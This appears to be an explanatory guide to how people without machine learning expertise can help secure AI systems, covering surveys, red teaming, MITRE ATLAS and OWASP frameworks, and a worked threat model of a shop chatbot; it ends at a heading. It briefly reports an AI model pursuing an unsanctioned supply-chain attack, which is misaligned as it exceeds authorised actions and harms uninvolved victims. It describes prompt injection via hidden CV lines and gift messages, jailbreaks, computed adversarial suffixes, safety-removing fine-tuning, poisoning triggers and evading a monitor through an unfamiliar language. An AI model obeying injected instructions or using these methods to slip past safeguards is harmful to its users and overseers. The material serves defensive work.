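# How people without machine learning expertise can help secure AI systems with open tools

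## AI security and the people who could help with it

AI security is the work of protecting AI systems, and the people and data they affect, from deliberate attack and misuse. It draws on computer security, the practice of defending networks and software against intruders, and machine learning, the practice of building programs that learn their behaviour from examples instead of following hand-written rules. The two fields developed largely separately, and few people are good at both. A company that runs a chatbot or an automated hiring system may not employ anyone who is.

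Much of the work doesn't need both, though. Someone who has never trained a model can still work out who might attack one and how, run a free scanner (a program that tries a standard set of known attacks), or describe a flaw clearly enough for the model's owner to fix it. Such people are non-specialists only in that they lack machine learning expertise, and they may well be experts in security, medicine, a language or some other field.

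### The layers of an AI system and the attacks on them

An AI system has roughly four layers. The first is the training data, the examples from which the system learns. The second is the model, a very large set of numbers that a training program adjusts until the model's outputs fit the examples. Predictive models sort or score things, as a spam filter does. Generative models, such as the language models behind chatbots, produce text or pictures. The third layer is the application, the ordinary software around the model. It includes the chat window, the developer's standing instructions to the model, and the code that fetches documents for the model to read. The fourth is the tools through which the system can act, for example by sending email or running code. A system that takes such actions is an agent. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of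 attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides AI systems more finely and also treats training, testing and deployment as components, but four layers are enough to locate the main attacks.

In data poisoning, an attacker who can reach the training data plants examples in it that change what the model learns. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) recounts how users fed abuse to Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned from its conversations on Twitter. Within 24 hours, Tay was posting harmful tweets of its own. The users didn't need to break into anything. An attacker also doesn't need to control much of the data. Vassilev, in slides for a NIST talk, says about 0.001% of it, or one item in 100,000, is enough to cause failures.

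Attackers can target the model itself through its inputs. They usually fool a classifier, a predictive model that sorts inputs into categories, by altering an input so slightly that a person would barely notice. Vassilev and colleagues mention stop signs that a vision system mistook for speed limit signs. Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, cite criminals who used the same idea for money, getting past the face recognition of the Chinese payments company Ant Group to impersonate its customers. The corresponding attack on a language model is the jailbreak, an input that gets the model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. For example, a chatbot might refuse to tell a user how to make a poison, then answer when the user rewords the request.

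Prompt injection is an application-layer problem in which instructions hidden in text that an AI system reads turn the system against its user or owner. Suppose an employer has a language model rank job applications, and one applicant adds a line to a CV, in type too faint for a person to see, telling the model to shortlist that CV. The software passes the CV to the model as material to assess, but the model may follow the line as an order. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), an audit of such hiring systems, distinguishes this indirect attack, where the instruction arrives inside a document, from a direct one, where somebody types in an instruction to override the developer's own. It also points out that an instruction to waive a mandatory qualification and shortlist a candidate is an attack if an ordinary evaluator gives it, but a valid exception if an authorised administrator does. This matters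 a lot for who can do security work, because telling the two apart requires knowing the employer's rules, which nobody can learn by examining the model.

An attack can do more harm when the model can use tools. If the hiring system can also send email, the hidden line might make it forward the other applicants' files to a stranger. *My Favorite Findings From the AI Security Decisions Report* (Zeltser, 2026) describes a survey of more than 300 security professionals. In the survey, the parts of a system least likely to have their own protections were those that make agents possible: the software connecting the model to its tools, the text flowing through the agent as it works, and the credentials it uses to act. When asked what worried them, respondents most often named the text and the credentials.

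Much of this is familiar to people who have never trained a model. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) observe in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that most AI systems are one or more models inside many layers of traditional software, and that attackers target the weakest part, whether it is a model or not. An attacker may get further with a stolen password to the document store than with any clever prompt.

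### How the gap came to light

In an October 2020 post, Microsoft reported that 25 of the 28 businesses it surveyed "indicated that they don't have the right tools in place" to secure their machine learning systems and were explicitly looking for guidance. Security analysts generally considered the risk futuristic.

The widely repeated figure of 25 of 28 is slightly off. It comes from interviews that Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) had published earlier that year in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (not the later NIST catalogue of the same name). Their introduction also gives 25 of 28, but their results give 22 of 25, because three government bodies did not answer the question satisfactorily. This barely changes the share, which is 89% on the first count and 88% on the second. The make-up of the sample matters more. Ten of the 28 were cybersecurity organisations and five were in healthcare,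 there were no startups, and most were based in the United States or Europe. If anything, one would expect such a group to be ahead of other organisations.

The team interviewed two people at each organisation, the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for security (in smaller places these were sometimes the same person). Many security analysts wrongly assumed that the popular free libraries for building models were secure against manipulation because big companies had released and presumably tested them. Some organisations bought machine learning as a service and expected the seller to have dealt with the problem. Only five of the 28 organisations claimed a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning, and only six were ready to assign staff to it.

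Siva Kumar and colleagues asked for a shared, searchable collection of attacks, preferably an extension of ATT&CK, the catalogue of hacking techniques that the non-profit organisation MITRE maintains and that security analysts already used every day. In an October post, Microsoft launched such a collection, the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, which it made with MITRE and with contributions from 11 organisations. The matrix was intended mainly for security analysts and copied ATT&CK's layout so that they would not have to learn a new scheme. It was based on the belief that presenting attacks on AI in a form analysts already know is easier than training them as machine learning engineers. MITRE ATLAS later grew out of the matrix.

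Mink and colleagues used the freelancing site Upwork to hire 21 data scientists and data engineers who worked with machine learning, and interviewed each for about 80 minutes. Nearly half did not know that such attacks existed. Only one had ever put a defence in place. Almost none had tested a model against an attacker before release, and none monitored a running model for attacks. The reasons were mostly not technical. Nobody had clearly assigned responsibility for defending the model, the machine learning and security teams hardly talked to each other, and when someone did want a defence, few were ready for use in a real product. Several interviewees regarded security as a different field, and only one, who worked for a defence contractor, had colleagues who knew both. Mink and colleagues caution that 21 freelancers don't represent the profession, and they designed the interviews to find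 out why defences were missing, not how often. The interviews do show that the 2020 gap had two sides, since most of these machine learning specialists were not specialists in security.

Kakkad and colleagues found weak evidence of the same thing in a survey of 12 professionals, some of them recruited at a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity. Respondents with a background in security tended to be more concerned about attacks on machine learning. The researchers found no such link for a background in machine learning, but I would not rely on that result, since a sample of 12 could easily miss a real link.

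The larger surveys of 2026 show more progress in assessing AI tools than in assigning responsibility for them. In the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026), 64% of organisations had some process for assessing the security of AI tools before deploying them, up from 37% a year earlier. However, 24% assessed a tool only once, about a third had no process, and the processes that exist are not necessarily good. Among more than 3,400 professionals in ISACA's *AI Pulse Poll Reveals Rampant Uncertainty on Enterprise Landscape* (2026), 20% did not know who would be responsible if an AI system caused harm, and 56% did not know how quickly they could halt one after a security incident. Zeltser's respondents named the head of security as the accountable person at fewer than half of their organisations, and one in eight organisations had not established accountability.

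The complaint of 2020, that nobody took AI security seriously, no longer holds, but people who know how to secure AI are still in short supply. Half the respondents to Pentera's *AI Security & Exposure Survey 2026* (2026) cited a lack of in-house expertise as a top barrier to securing AI. Pentera sells security testing and has an interest in that answer, but many of the security operations staff interviewed in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) also acknowledged that they did not understand what language models can do.

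### What language models changed

In a classic attack on an image classifier, the attacker works out which features of a picture most influence the model's answer, then changes those just enough to cause an error. This usually takes mathematics and code, whereas a jailbreak may take only a sentence. *Anyone Can Jailbreak* (Mustafa, Ye and colleagues, 2025) contrasts the older attacks, which required expert knowledge, with the many jailbreaks that everyday users write using only carefully worded prompts.

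From late 2022, anyone with a browser could talk to a capable language model. According to *Summon a Demon and Bind it* (2023), a study of people who attacked these models, public accounts of flaws appeared within hours of each big company's release. The people behind these accounts held many kinds of jobs, and formal teams for this kind of testing barely existed at the time.

Poisoning a training set, reconstructing a model from its answers, and explaining why a jailbreak works still tend to require technical skill. Anything that makes testing easier for well-meaning amateurs also makes attacks easier for everyone else, which is one reason to involve those amateurs in looking for flaws.

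### Four kinds of non-specialist

Security analysts have the most directly useful skills. They know how to model a threat, how to agree in advance what a tester may touch, and how to report a flaw without revealing it to criminals. Sinha and colleagues find these habits badly lacking in AI red teaming, the practice of attacking an AI system, with permission, to find its flaws before others do. Their review covered 69 papers on conventional red teams and 99 on AI red teams. None of the conventional teams had exploited an AI component, and the AI teams reported no preparatory stage and no scanning.

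Analysts lack an intuitive sense of how models fail. A conventional bug often comes from one isolated mistake that a small code change can fix, but a model may fail only in rare situations, for reasons nobody can trace, and some of its weaknesses have no known fix. Some people conclude that AI needs separate institutions for handling flaws, and that treating it like the rest of cybersecurity would hold the field back. Sinha and colleagues would rather add AI expertise to existing security teams, because attackers use both kinds of weakness together. Their argument seems better for systems that combine a model with a lot of ordinary software.

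Software developers know which documents reach the model, which credentials the agent holds, and what happens to its output. They are also the only people on this list who can change these things. But many now build on models they did not train and do not understand. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) says that the complexity of agents exceeds the expertise of typical developers and users. It calls for ready-made protections, such as sealed environments for running an agent's code, so that developers don't have to become experts in prompt injection first. Zeltser notes that employees outside engineering now also produce code with AI, often outside the company's usual security checks.

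Experts in other fields can recognise harms that security staff would miss. A pharmacist, for example, can tell a dangerous answer about doses from one that only sounds alarming, which a security analyst usually can't do. Sinha and colleagues advise red teams to consult psychologists or sociologists about psychological and social harms, and chemists or virologists about help with weapons. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) also recommends including managers, lawyers and risk staff, on the grounds that red teaming is a way of thinking as well as a technical exercise. But these experts tend to be unable to see how the system works inside, so they may recognise a bad answer at once without knowing whether it came from the model, a document it had read or a badly set filter.

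Members of the public far outnumber the other groups who could help, and they know how people use these systems in their own languages and for purposes the developer never considered. But they usually have no security training, no contact at the company and no clear idea of what they are allowed to try. Someone who finds a jailbreak by accident may not know it is worth reporting, or may post it publicly before the owner can respond. Some of the material is also unpleasant to read. Sinha and colleagues compare the risk to red teamers with the risk to content moderators, and recommend limiting their exposure and offering recovery services. People testing a chatbot on their own do not have these protections.

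## Deciding which tasks to open to non-specialists

Whether non-specialists should help secure AI systems depends on the task. For example, a pharmacist who can spot a dangerous answer about doses can't necessarily tell whether someone tampered with a model's training data. Each of the four main reasons for involving non-specialists supports different tasks and faces a different objection.

### Specialists are scarce

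Few people can test AI systems at an expert level, and *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) says that most of those who can do it at scale work for the labs that train the models. Companies that build applications on the models and public bodies share responsibility for security with the labs. But a company that is unable or unwilling to test its application thoroughly may simply trust that the underlying model is secure enough, and public bodies have rarely thought of testing as their job. Kennedy and colleagues call this the "responsibility gap" and want to close it with public red-teaming exercises that governments help to run.

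The paper gives no count of specialists, and several of its authors work for Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that organises such exercises. Still, the claim fits the shortage of in-house expertise that Pentera's respondents reported. A lab also can't test what it has never seen, such as the rules of an employer that uses its model in a hiring system.

A shortage of skilled testers does not by itself justify trusting unskilled ones. For *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2025) interviewed 26 people who organise or take part in red teaming. One, an expert on AI governance, was annoyed by how little the field respects testing as a skill. This interviewee saw no reason to believe the results of people who lacked a professional tester's training and whom companies had recruited more or less off the street.

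That is not a reason to doubt a tester who finds a flaw and writes down the steps, because the owner can repeat them whatever the tester's credentials. But it is a good reason to doubt a finding of no flaws, which depends on the tester's skill. Another interviewee compared red teaming to a rapid COVID test, where a positive result is probably correct but a negative one doesn't settle much. James Anderson likewise argued in a 1972 computer security study, cited by Singh and colleagues, that when a team of attackers fails to break into a system, its security remains unknown. So an organisation can accept reports of flaws from almost anyone, but should be much more selective about whom it believes when told that a system is safe.

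Good tools can make up for some missing skill. Lee and Kahng (2026), in *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution*, argue that domain experts, small companies and individual developers increasingly have to test their own applications without a large company's resources. They built a tool that helps people who write a model's instructions by proposing inputs the model may handle badly. The user marks wrong answers and briefly explains each error, and the tool generates similar cases for the user to label. After revising the instructions, the user compares the model's old and new answers on the growing collection of cases. In a study, 16 participants wrote more specific instructions and built larger test sets with this tool than with a baseline system. But the study measured how well participants got a model to follow their own rules, and an application that follows those rules may still fail against a determined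 attacker.

### Different people find different flaws

Members of an in-house team tend to have similar backgrounds and worry about the same things. Kennedy and colleagues repeat a common criticism that such teams know too much about what they are testing, rely on the developer's categories of harm, and have members who are too alike. Singh and colleagues add that testers need some knowledge of a system to know where to look, but those who know it well tend to look for the kinds of failure it has had before.

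At a public exercise, a community college student tested a model by asking about her small home town in India, and got only a general answer. A developer is unlikely to have that town on a test list. Gaps in a system's knowledge can become security flaws, though a vague answer about a town is not one. The December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute describes how an attacker may get past a system's safeguards by talking to the main model in a language that a weaker monitoring model doesn't understand. A tester who speaks that language can find in minutes a gap that other testers may never find.

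In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) review earlier research showing that red-teaming datasets come overwhelmingly from institutions in the Global North and are mostly in English. They also argue that testers who picture every threat as a malicious person overlook harm to ordinary users. For example, one study they cite found that, even without an attack, language models assigned less prestigious jobs and harsher criminal judgements to speakers of African American English than to speakers of Standard American English.

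Crowds tend to find the easiest flaws. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) compared six red-teaming exercises, most of them by AI companies. Crowd workers and visitors to live events had little time, so they mostly stuck to areas where attacks succeeded quickly. Risks that are harder to provoke may have gone untested. Hand-picked experts had fewer limits on time and computing power, sometimes received versions of a model without its safeguards, and explored risks in more detail.

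Pay can make the problem worse. In an exercise by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, some crowd workers wrote a template asking for an insult starting with a given letter about a given group, then reused it with different groups and letters. Singh and colleagues explain that this let the workers finish more tasks and earn more, whether or not the attacks were useful.

Easy flaws matter because real attacks are often less sophisticated than those in academic papers, as *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* points out, and because ordinary users will stumble on these flaws too. Organisers can also get participants to look for a wider range of problems. At a 2023 exercise at DEF CON, a hacker conference, they gave participants 21 categories of harm to work through. But one of Singh and colleagues' interviewees said that people with a list mostly report problems on it, even when organisers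 encourage them to look further. It is therefore better to use a list for checking known problems and open instructions for finding unknown ones.

Neither gives a crowd the time or access that the hardest attacks require, so organisers need a way to pass promising leads or people on to a smaller team. Humane Intelligence did this in 2024 by choosing the red team for an exercise at a security conference from the 30 top scorers in an open online exercise with 457 participants.

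### People who know a setting recognise its harms

Sometimes a test needs one person with the right knowledge more than a large and varied group. Singh and colleagues interviewed a physician and machine learning expert who had seen many papers in which models did well on practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. The physician thought that these questions don't really reflect the practice of medicine, and that people who practise it know where a model might help and how it might fail. Another interviewee worried more about a medical system giving wrong advice than about it swearing, but said they had no way of knowing which advice was wrong.

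This knowledge is most important where people disagree about what counts as harm. Singh and colleagues borrow a distinction from Feffer and colleagues between risks that people define in the same way, such as leaking private information, and risks whose definition they dispute, such as unfairness. Lee and Kahng give the example of a small online community that wants to allow playful slang that a standard filter would block. An outsider can usually check for a leak, but the members of this community are the best judges of when its slang stops being playful.

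These experts usually see a system only once it is finished, and many of its flaws aren't visible from a chat window. This is the main complaint in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, which argues that failures can come from decisions people made long before anyone wrote code. A recruiter who tests the hiring system can see that it ranked a weak candidate first, but not that it has permission to email applicants' files to strangers or that old files are sitting in an unprotected backup. Even a flaw in the model may need a repair elsewhere. One of Singh and colleagues' interviewees said that the solution is often to change the software around the model.

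This is a reason to involve non-specialists earlier rather than leave them out. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* divides the life of an AI system into seven stages: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. Several of these stages raise questions that require no machine learning expertise. At inception, a recruiter or a lawyer can ask whether the employer needs AI to rank applicants at all, and what the system must never do. During design, they can ask how applicants might game it, or whether managers will come to rely on it too much. When the developers choose the training data, someone should ask whose applications are missing from it. At retirement, someone has to check whether personal data remains in backups.

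The paper reports no trial of this scheme and acknowledges that coordinating so many people would be hard. The scheme also depends on the company giving them access before launch, which outsiders can rarely insist on.

### The public has a stake in how systems are judged

There is also a case for including non-specialists even if they never find a flaw. Deciding what counts as a failure involves a value judgement, and the people who live with the results have a claim to take part. Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024), in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem*, observe that developers present red teaming as proof of their responsibility and regulators count on it to prevent harm, while the public knows very little about it.

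Singh and colleagues suggest judging systems by a "reasonable expectation of safety", which means asking whether a person expected to be safe, for example because they followed the owner's rules for using the system, and whether the public would consider that expectation reasonable. Their example is a passenger whom Air Canada's chatbot misinformed about refunds on bereavement fares. The airline argued that the correct information was elsewhere on its website. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia held the airline liable because it had not explained why customers should have to check one part of its website against another.

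But public participation can easily end up reassuring people without doing much to protect them. Feffer and colleagues say that using red teaming as a catch-all answer to regulators' concerns "verges on security theater". Organisers of only three of the six exercises published specific examples of the harmful behaviour they found, although some of the others had good reasons to keep theirs private. One person who took part in a developer's red-teaming exercise told Singh and colleagues that it was never clear what had changed as a result. A student at the DEF CON exercise worried that the companies were harvesting participants' data while appearing to listen to communities. The public also usually gets to judge only finished systems, which Singh and colleagues liken to flagging posts on social media. One person who had helped organise a public event doubted that people care about the details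 of how AI is made, and thought they just want protection.

Organisers can guard against security theatre by settling some questions beforehand. The list from Feffer and colleagues includes who will see the results, who is in charge of fixing the problems and how anyone will know whether the fixes work. An organisation that can't answer these should postpone the event. Some events are worthwhile as education because participants see for themselves how easily a model goes wrong, but organisers should be clear about whether they are after that or better security. The public's stake is a good reason to publish results and let outsiders help define harm, but a weak reason to give anyone a particular technical task.

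### Sorting the tasks

Whether a non-specialist can take on a task depends largely on the access and knowledge it requires and the damage a mistake could do. There are roughly four levels of access. Almost anyone can use a chat window. A programming interface lets a tester's software send a model many requests automatically, usually for a fee. Source code shows how the application around the model works. Model weights are the numbers that make up the model, and someone who has them can study or alter it freely. The damage ratings below are judgements, not measurements.

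| Task | Access needed | Knowledge needed | Damage if done badly | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding what a planned system must never do | None | The setting and its rules | Low: a missed risk | Managers, lawyers, experts in the field concerned |
| Listing likely attackers and attacks | Design documents | Basic security, how people use the system | Low to moderate: effort spent on the wrong threats | Security analysts, with developers |
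| Judging answers in one's own field, language or community | Chat window | That field, language or community | Low to moderate: wrong verdicts, exposure to distressing material | Experts in other fields, members of the public |
| Trying jailbreaks by hand | Chat window | Persistence, a clear understanding of scope | Moderate: a suspended account, a working attack made public | Security analysts, members of the public in an organised exercise |
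| Running a standard scan | Programming interface | Basic technical skills, how to read the score | Moderate: a large bill, an overloaded service, false confidence | Software developers, security analysts |
| Checking what an application can read and do | Source code | Software development | Moderate: a missed flaw, a broken feature | Software developers |
| Testing an agent for prompt injection | Programming interface and an isolated copy of the system | Software development and security | High: real emails sent, real files deleted | Developers and security analysts together |
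| Testing the best-defended models | Chat window or programming interface | Long experience of attacking models | High: a false all-clear, a leaked jailbreak | Specialists |
| Judging dangerous biology or chemistry | Chat window, sometimes a version without safeguards | Advanced training in that science | Very high: the spread of dangerous information | Vetted biologists and chemists |
| Checking for poisoned training data | Training data and model weights | Machine learning | High: a false all-clear | Specialists |
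| Computing attacks from a model's weights | Model weights | Machine learning and mathematics | High: an attack that also works on other models | Specialists |

The access a task requires is a poor guide to its difficulty. Asking a chatbot about a dangerous pathogen takes no more access than asking it for a recipe, but very few people can judge the answer about the pathogen. An organisation therefore can't decide which tasks to open to non-specialists only by whether they can be done in a chat window.

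The possible damage deserves the most weight. A mistake in a chat window usually affects only the conversation, though Singh and colleagues warn that people in the US who test models without permission may lose their accounts or be sued, even if they mean well. A mistake with an agent can affect people who have nothing to do with the test, and an agent may also do something nobody authorised. In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published an analysis of why Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, had pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they rely on. Volunteers should therefore not test agents that have real credentials and an open internet connection.

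For the hiring system, a recruiter and a lawyer could first write down which qualifications no instruction may waive, and who can authorise an exception. A security analyst could then work out who would want to cheat the system and how they might try. The developer might notice that the model can send email but doesn't need to, and removing that permission is much easier than testing every way of abusing it. Next, the recruiter could judge how the system ranks a set of invented CVs, some containing hidden instructions. Job seekers with different languages and career histories could try their own CVs on a copy of the system that holds no real applicants' files. The analyst would reproduce whatever problems they found and decide what to pass on. If the employer had trained the model on old applications, it would also need a specialist, because someone could have tampered with them.

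### Work that stays with specialists

Someone who has a model's weights can calculate attacks instead of guessing them. A program adds a string of characters to a forbidden request, works out which changes to the string would make the model more likely to comply, keeps the best change and repeats this many times. *Security practices in AI development* (Spelda and Stritecky, 2025) describes a 2023 study in which strings found this way worked for a wide range of requests and against several models. A non-specialist may be able to run published code for such an attack, but it takes mathematical training to tell whether a failed attack means that the model is robust or that the search was badly set up. A successful string is also risky to keep, since it may work on models whose owners never agreed to a test.

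An attacker with a model's weights can also retrain it. Spelda and Stritecky cite research in which fewer than 100 examples were enough to undo a model's safety training. So if a model's weights are public, there is little point in asking volunteers whether its safeguards can be removed. Testing what the model can do without them is more useful, and for the most dangerous subjects that again requires experts.

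Poisoned training data is hard to detect because a poisoned model may behave perfectly until its input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase, that only the attacker knows. Spelda and Stritecky compare the problem to testing ordinary software, where the number of possible paths through a program grows exponentially with the number of decisions. Twenty yes-or-no decisions in a row allow more than a million paths, so testers have to generalise from a sample, and an attacker who poisons a model has chosen a failure that the sample will probably miss.

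Specialists can examine the training data and the inside of the model, although even they can't be sure of finding any poisoning. Non-specialists can help by checking the records of where the data came from and who could change it.

Testing models on dangerous biology and chemistry requires specialists in those fields, who may know nothing about machine learning. A layperson can see whether a model refused a request, but not whether its answer would work. The UK AI Security Institute cautions that a model's compliance may not indicate real danger, because the information could be wrong or too difficult for a novice to use. Even people with PhDs or equivalent experience scored only 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry on the institute's own test questions. The institute scored laboratory instructions written by models on a ten-point scale, where anything below five lacked an essential component,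 and then checked in a real laboratory whether some of them were feasible.

Novices' role in this research is to participate in controlled studies. In one study by the institute, non-experts who used advanced models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for a virology task, compared with non-experts who had only the internet. Researchers need novices to measure that kind of help and experts to score the results safely and reliably.

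The best-defended models now take even experts a long time to break. The institute compared two leading systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. It found that experts needed 10 minutes to develop a jailbreak that worked across requests about biological misuse on the first system, and over 7 hours on the second. It expects that a novice would need far longer to develop an attack like the one on the second system, so a volunteer who tries and fails for an afternoon learns almost nothing about how secure such a model is.

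Most systems are not that well defended. Biological misuse is one of the most heavily protected subjects, and the institute often found it much easier to get past safeguards on others. Some very recent systems still fell to widely available basic jailbreaks. More capable models were not reliably harder to attack either. In a public competition, differences in capability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks. A non-specialist therefore shouldn't assume that a model is too advanced to be worth testing.

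## Listing the threats to an AI system with open frameworks

Before testing an AI system, someone has to decide which attacks to test for. Threat analysis, which security staff usually call threat modelling, means working out who might attack a system, how, and with what effect. It requires no machine learning expertise and can start before the system exists. People who start from a blank page mostly list attacks they have already heard about, so several organisations publish free frameworks, which are structured lists of attacks or risks with agreed names. According to *MITRE ATLAS* (2026), a note on one of these frameworks by the software consultancy Thoughtworks, teams without such a vocabulary often overlook security risks or reduce them to a box-ticking exercise.

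### How MITRE ATLAS works

MITRE ATLAS, which grew out of the 2020 matrix, is a catalogue of what attackers do to AI systems. It has four main kinds of entry:

- A tactic is something an attacker wants to achieve at one stage of an attack, such as getting into the system or taking data out of it.
- A technique is a way of achieving it. Some techniques have sub-techniques. Under prompt injection, for example, ATLAS lists the direct and indirect kinds and also a triggered kind, which takes effect when something happens, such as an email arriving.
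- A mitigation is a defence.
- A case study describes one attack or exercise from beginning to end. MITRE (2023) mentions one in which attackers fooled a tax authority's facial recognition system and caused losses of over $77 million.

Each technique also has a label for the kinds of system it applies to, so someone with a chatbot can skip attacks on image classifiers. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) introduced another label for each technique's maturity. "Feasible" means the technique has worked in research, "Demonstrated" means it has worked in a red-team exercise or on a realistic system, and "Realized" means a real attacker has used it.

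ATLAS takes its layout from ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of conventional hacking. In the July 2026 release, MITRE (2026) links 14 of the 16 tactics in ATLAS to a counterpart in ATT&CK. The other two are gaining access to a model and preparing an attack on it, for instance by training a copy to practise on. An analyst who knows ATT&CK therefore has few new tactics to learn, although many of the techniques listed under the familiar ones will be new. The shared layout also makes it easier to describe an attack that starts with a stolen password and ends with a poisoned model.

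ATLAS is growing quickly. In September 2025 it had 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques, 26 mitigations and 33 case studies. The May 2026 release listed 101 techniques (MITRE, 2026), and the July release, version 2026.07, has at least 36 mitigations. In August, the training company EC-Council counted 170 techniques, probably including sub-techniques, and 57 case studies. ATLAS is still much smaller than ATT&CK, whose section on business computing had 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques in October (MITRE, *Updates*, 2026). ATLAS now has a new release every month (Cunningham and Dotter, *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, 2026), so anyone who uses it should record the version.

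Non-specialists can apply many of the mitigations MITRE lists. MITRE labels each one as policy, conventional security or AI. Of the first 35 in the July release, 19 are policy or conventional security, such as limiting how many requests a user can send. Some of the 16 AI mitigations also require no machine learning, such as having a person approve an agent's actions.

### Which framework to open first

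OWASP, a non-profit community best known for its list of common web application flaws, publishes two shorter lists. OWASP (2026) released the latest Top 10 for large language model (LLM) applications in August, with explanations, attack scenarios and defences for each risk. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, prompt injection comes first and the disclosure of sensitive information second. Excessive agency, which means giving a model more power to act than it needs, is third. Weak points in the supply chain are fourth, and poisoned data or models fifth. Unbounded consumption, which means letting users run up costs or exhaust the service, is sixth. The last four are misinformation, the exposure of hidden context (such as the model's standing instructions), weaknesses in vectors and embeddings, and careless handling of the model's output.

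In December 2025, OWASP (2025) released the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which covers what can go wrong once a model acts through tools. Its entries include tool misuse and agent goal hijack, where an attacker changes what the agent is trying to do. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, a summary by the security vendor Aikido, highlights the list's principle of "least agency", which means giving an agent only as much autonomy as its task requires.

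The OWASP AI Exchange is a larger reference that matches threats to the parts of a system they affect and to the controls that counter them. It also explains how to test those controls. Its testing guide, *AI security testing*, has separate procedures for agents and for systems that search a collection of documents before answering.

The NIST catalogue by Vassilev and colleagues classifies attacks by the type of system, the stage at which they happen, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. For generative models it distinguishes four goals: making the system unavailable, corrupting its output, extracting private information and getting around restrictions on its use. The classification helps readers rule out attacks they can't address themselves. For example, a shop that rents its model from another company can do little about attacks that require control over the training data,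 except ask the supplier about them.

| Framework | What a reader can find out from it | Best for |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications | Which risks to look at first in an application built on a language model | Beginners, software developers |
| OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications | What else can go wrong when the model can act | Anyone whose system uses tools |
| MITRE ATLAS | How attackers proceed step by step, and whether anyone has really used a technique | Security analysts |
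| OWASP AI Exchange | Which controls counter a threat, and how to test them | Developers and analysts planning a test |
| NIST's taxonomy | What kind of attack something is, and what the attacker needs for it | Readers of research, people writing policies |

Beginners should start with the Top 10 for LLM Applications because it is short, includes defences and points to the other frameworks. OWASP (2026) says the new edition includes mappings to NIST and ATLAS, and a separate OWASP "crosswalk" connects its guidance to other security frameworks. Security analysts who know ATT&CK can reasonably start with ATLAS instead.

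A description of the system should come before any of these frameworks. Under MITRE's own advice on red teaming, the team first writes down what the system is for, who uses it, what sensitive data it holds and what could happen if it failed. It then draws the components and the flow of data between them, and only after that uses ATLAS to find relevant attacks.

### An example: a shop's support chatbot

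Suppose an online shop has a chatbot that reads customers' messages and order records and can issue refunds. Most orders cost about £40, but some cost as much as £900. The data flows like this:

1. A customer signs in and types a message. The shop's software adds its standing instructions and sends both to a language model that another company runs.
2. If the model needs to see an order, it produces a lookup request with an order number. The software fetches the record from the order database and adds it to the text the model is reading. The record contains the items, the prices, the delivery address and any gift message the buyer typed.
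3. If the model decides to give a refund, it produces an order number and an amount. The software sends these to the payment service along with a secret key, which the shop keeps in the chatbot's settings file.
4. The model's reply appears in the customer's browser.

Untrusted text enters through the customer's message and through the gift message, which is easy to miss because it comes from the shop's own database. The shop lets people who receive a gift ask the chatbot about returning it. When they do, the model reads a gift message that somebody else wrote and that the recipient may never see.

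The shop should also distrust the model's output. If the model has followed an attacker's instructions, the attacker has in effect written the refund request. So the most important boundary in this system is between the model and the payment service.

The next step is to go through the flow and ask who might want to abuse each part. For example, a dishonest customer may want money, and a violent former partner may want an address. The team can then use the OWASP lists and ATLAS to name the threats and look for any it has missed. The table below lists five threats, with scores from 1 (low) to 3 (high) for likelihood and harm before the shop adds any defences. The shop and the scores are invented.

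| Threat | Framework entry | Likelihood × harm | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer types instructions that get the chatbot to grant an undeserved refund | ATLAS: LLM Prompt Injection (Direct), AI Agent Tool Invocation. OWASP: Excessive Agency | 3 × 3 = 9 | A refund limit in the payment software, which the model cannot change |
| Someone gets another customer's address by asking about their order | ATLAS: Data from AI Services. OWASP: Sensitive Information Disclosure | 2 × 3 = 6 | Lookup software that checks who has signed in |
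| A thief finds the payment key in the settings file | ATLAS: Credentials from AI Agent Configuration. OWASP: Identity and Privilege Abuse | 1 × 3 = 3 | A separate, protected store for the key |
| Instructions in a gift message make the chatbot send the recipient to a fake payment page | ATLAS: LLM Prompt Injection (Indirect). OWASP: Agent Goal Hijack | 1 × 2 = 2 | Leaving gift messages out of what the model reads |
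| Someone floods the chatbot with long messages to run up the bill | OWASP: Unbounded Consumption | 2 × 1 = 2 | A limit on messages per account and a monthly spending cap |

The undeserved refund comes first because any customer can try it and profit from it, and one success could cost the shop £900. Stealing the key might do even more damage, but the thief has to get into the shop's computers first. The gift message and the flood have the same score. The shop might deal with the gift message first anyway, because it harms customers and a developer can fix it in a few minutes.

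Several threats match more than one framework entry. ATLAS breaks the refund attack into steps, while the OWASP entry identifies the design mistake that makes the attack worthwhile. The team does not need to find every match, because the mapping is for looking up known defences and explaining the threat to other people, and one good entry is usually enough for that.

### Choosing defences that hold

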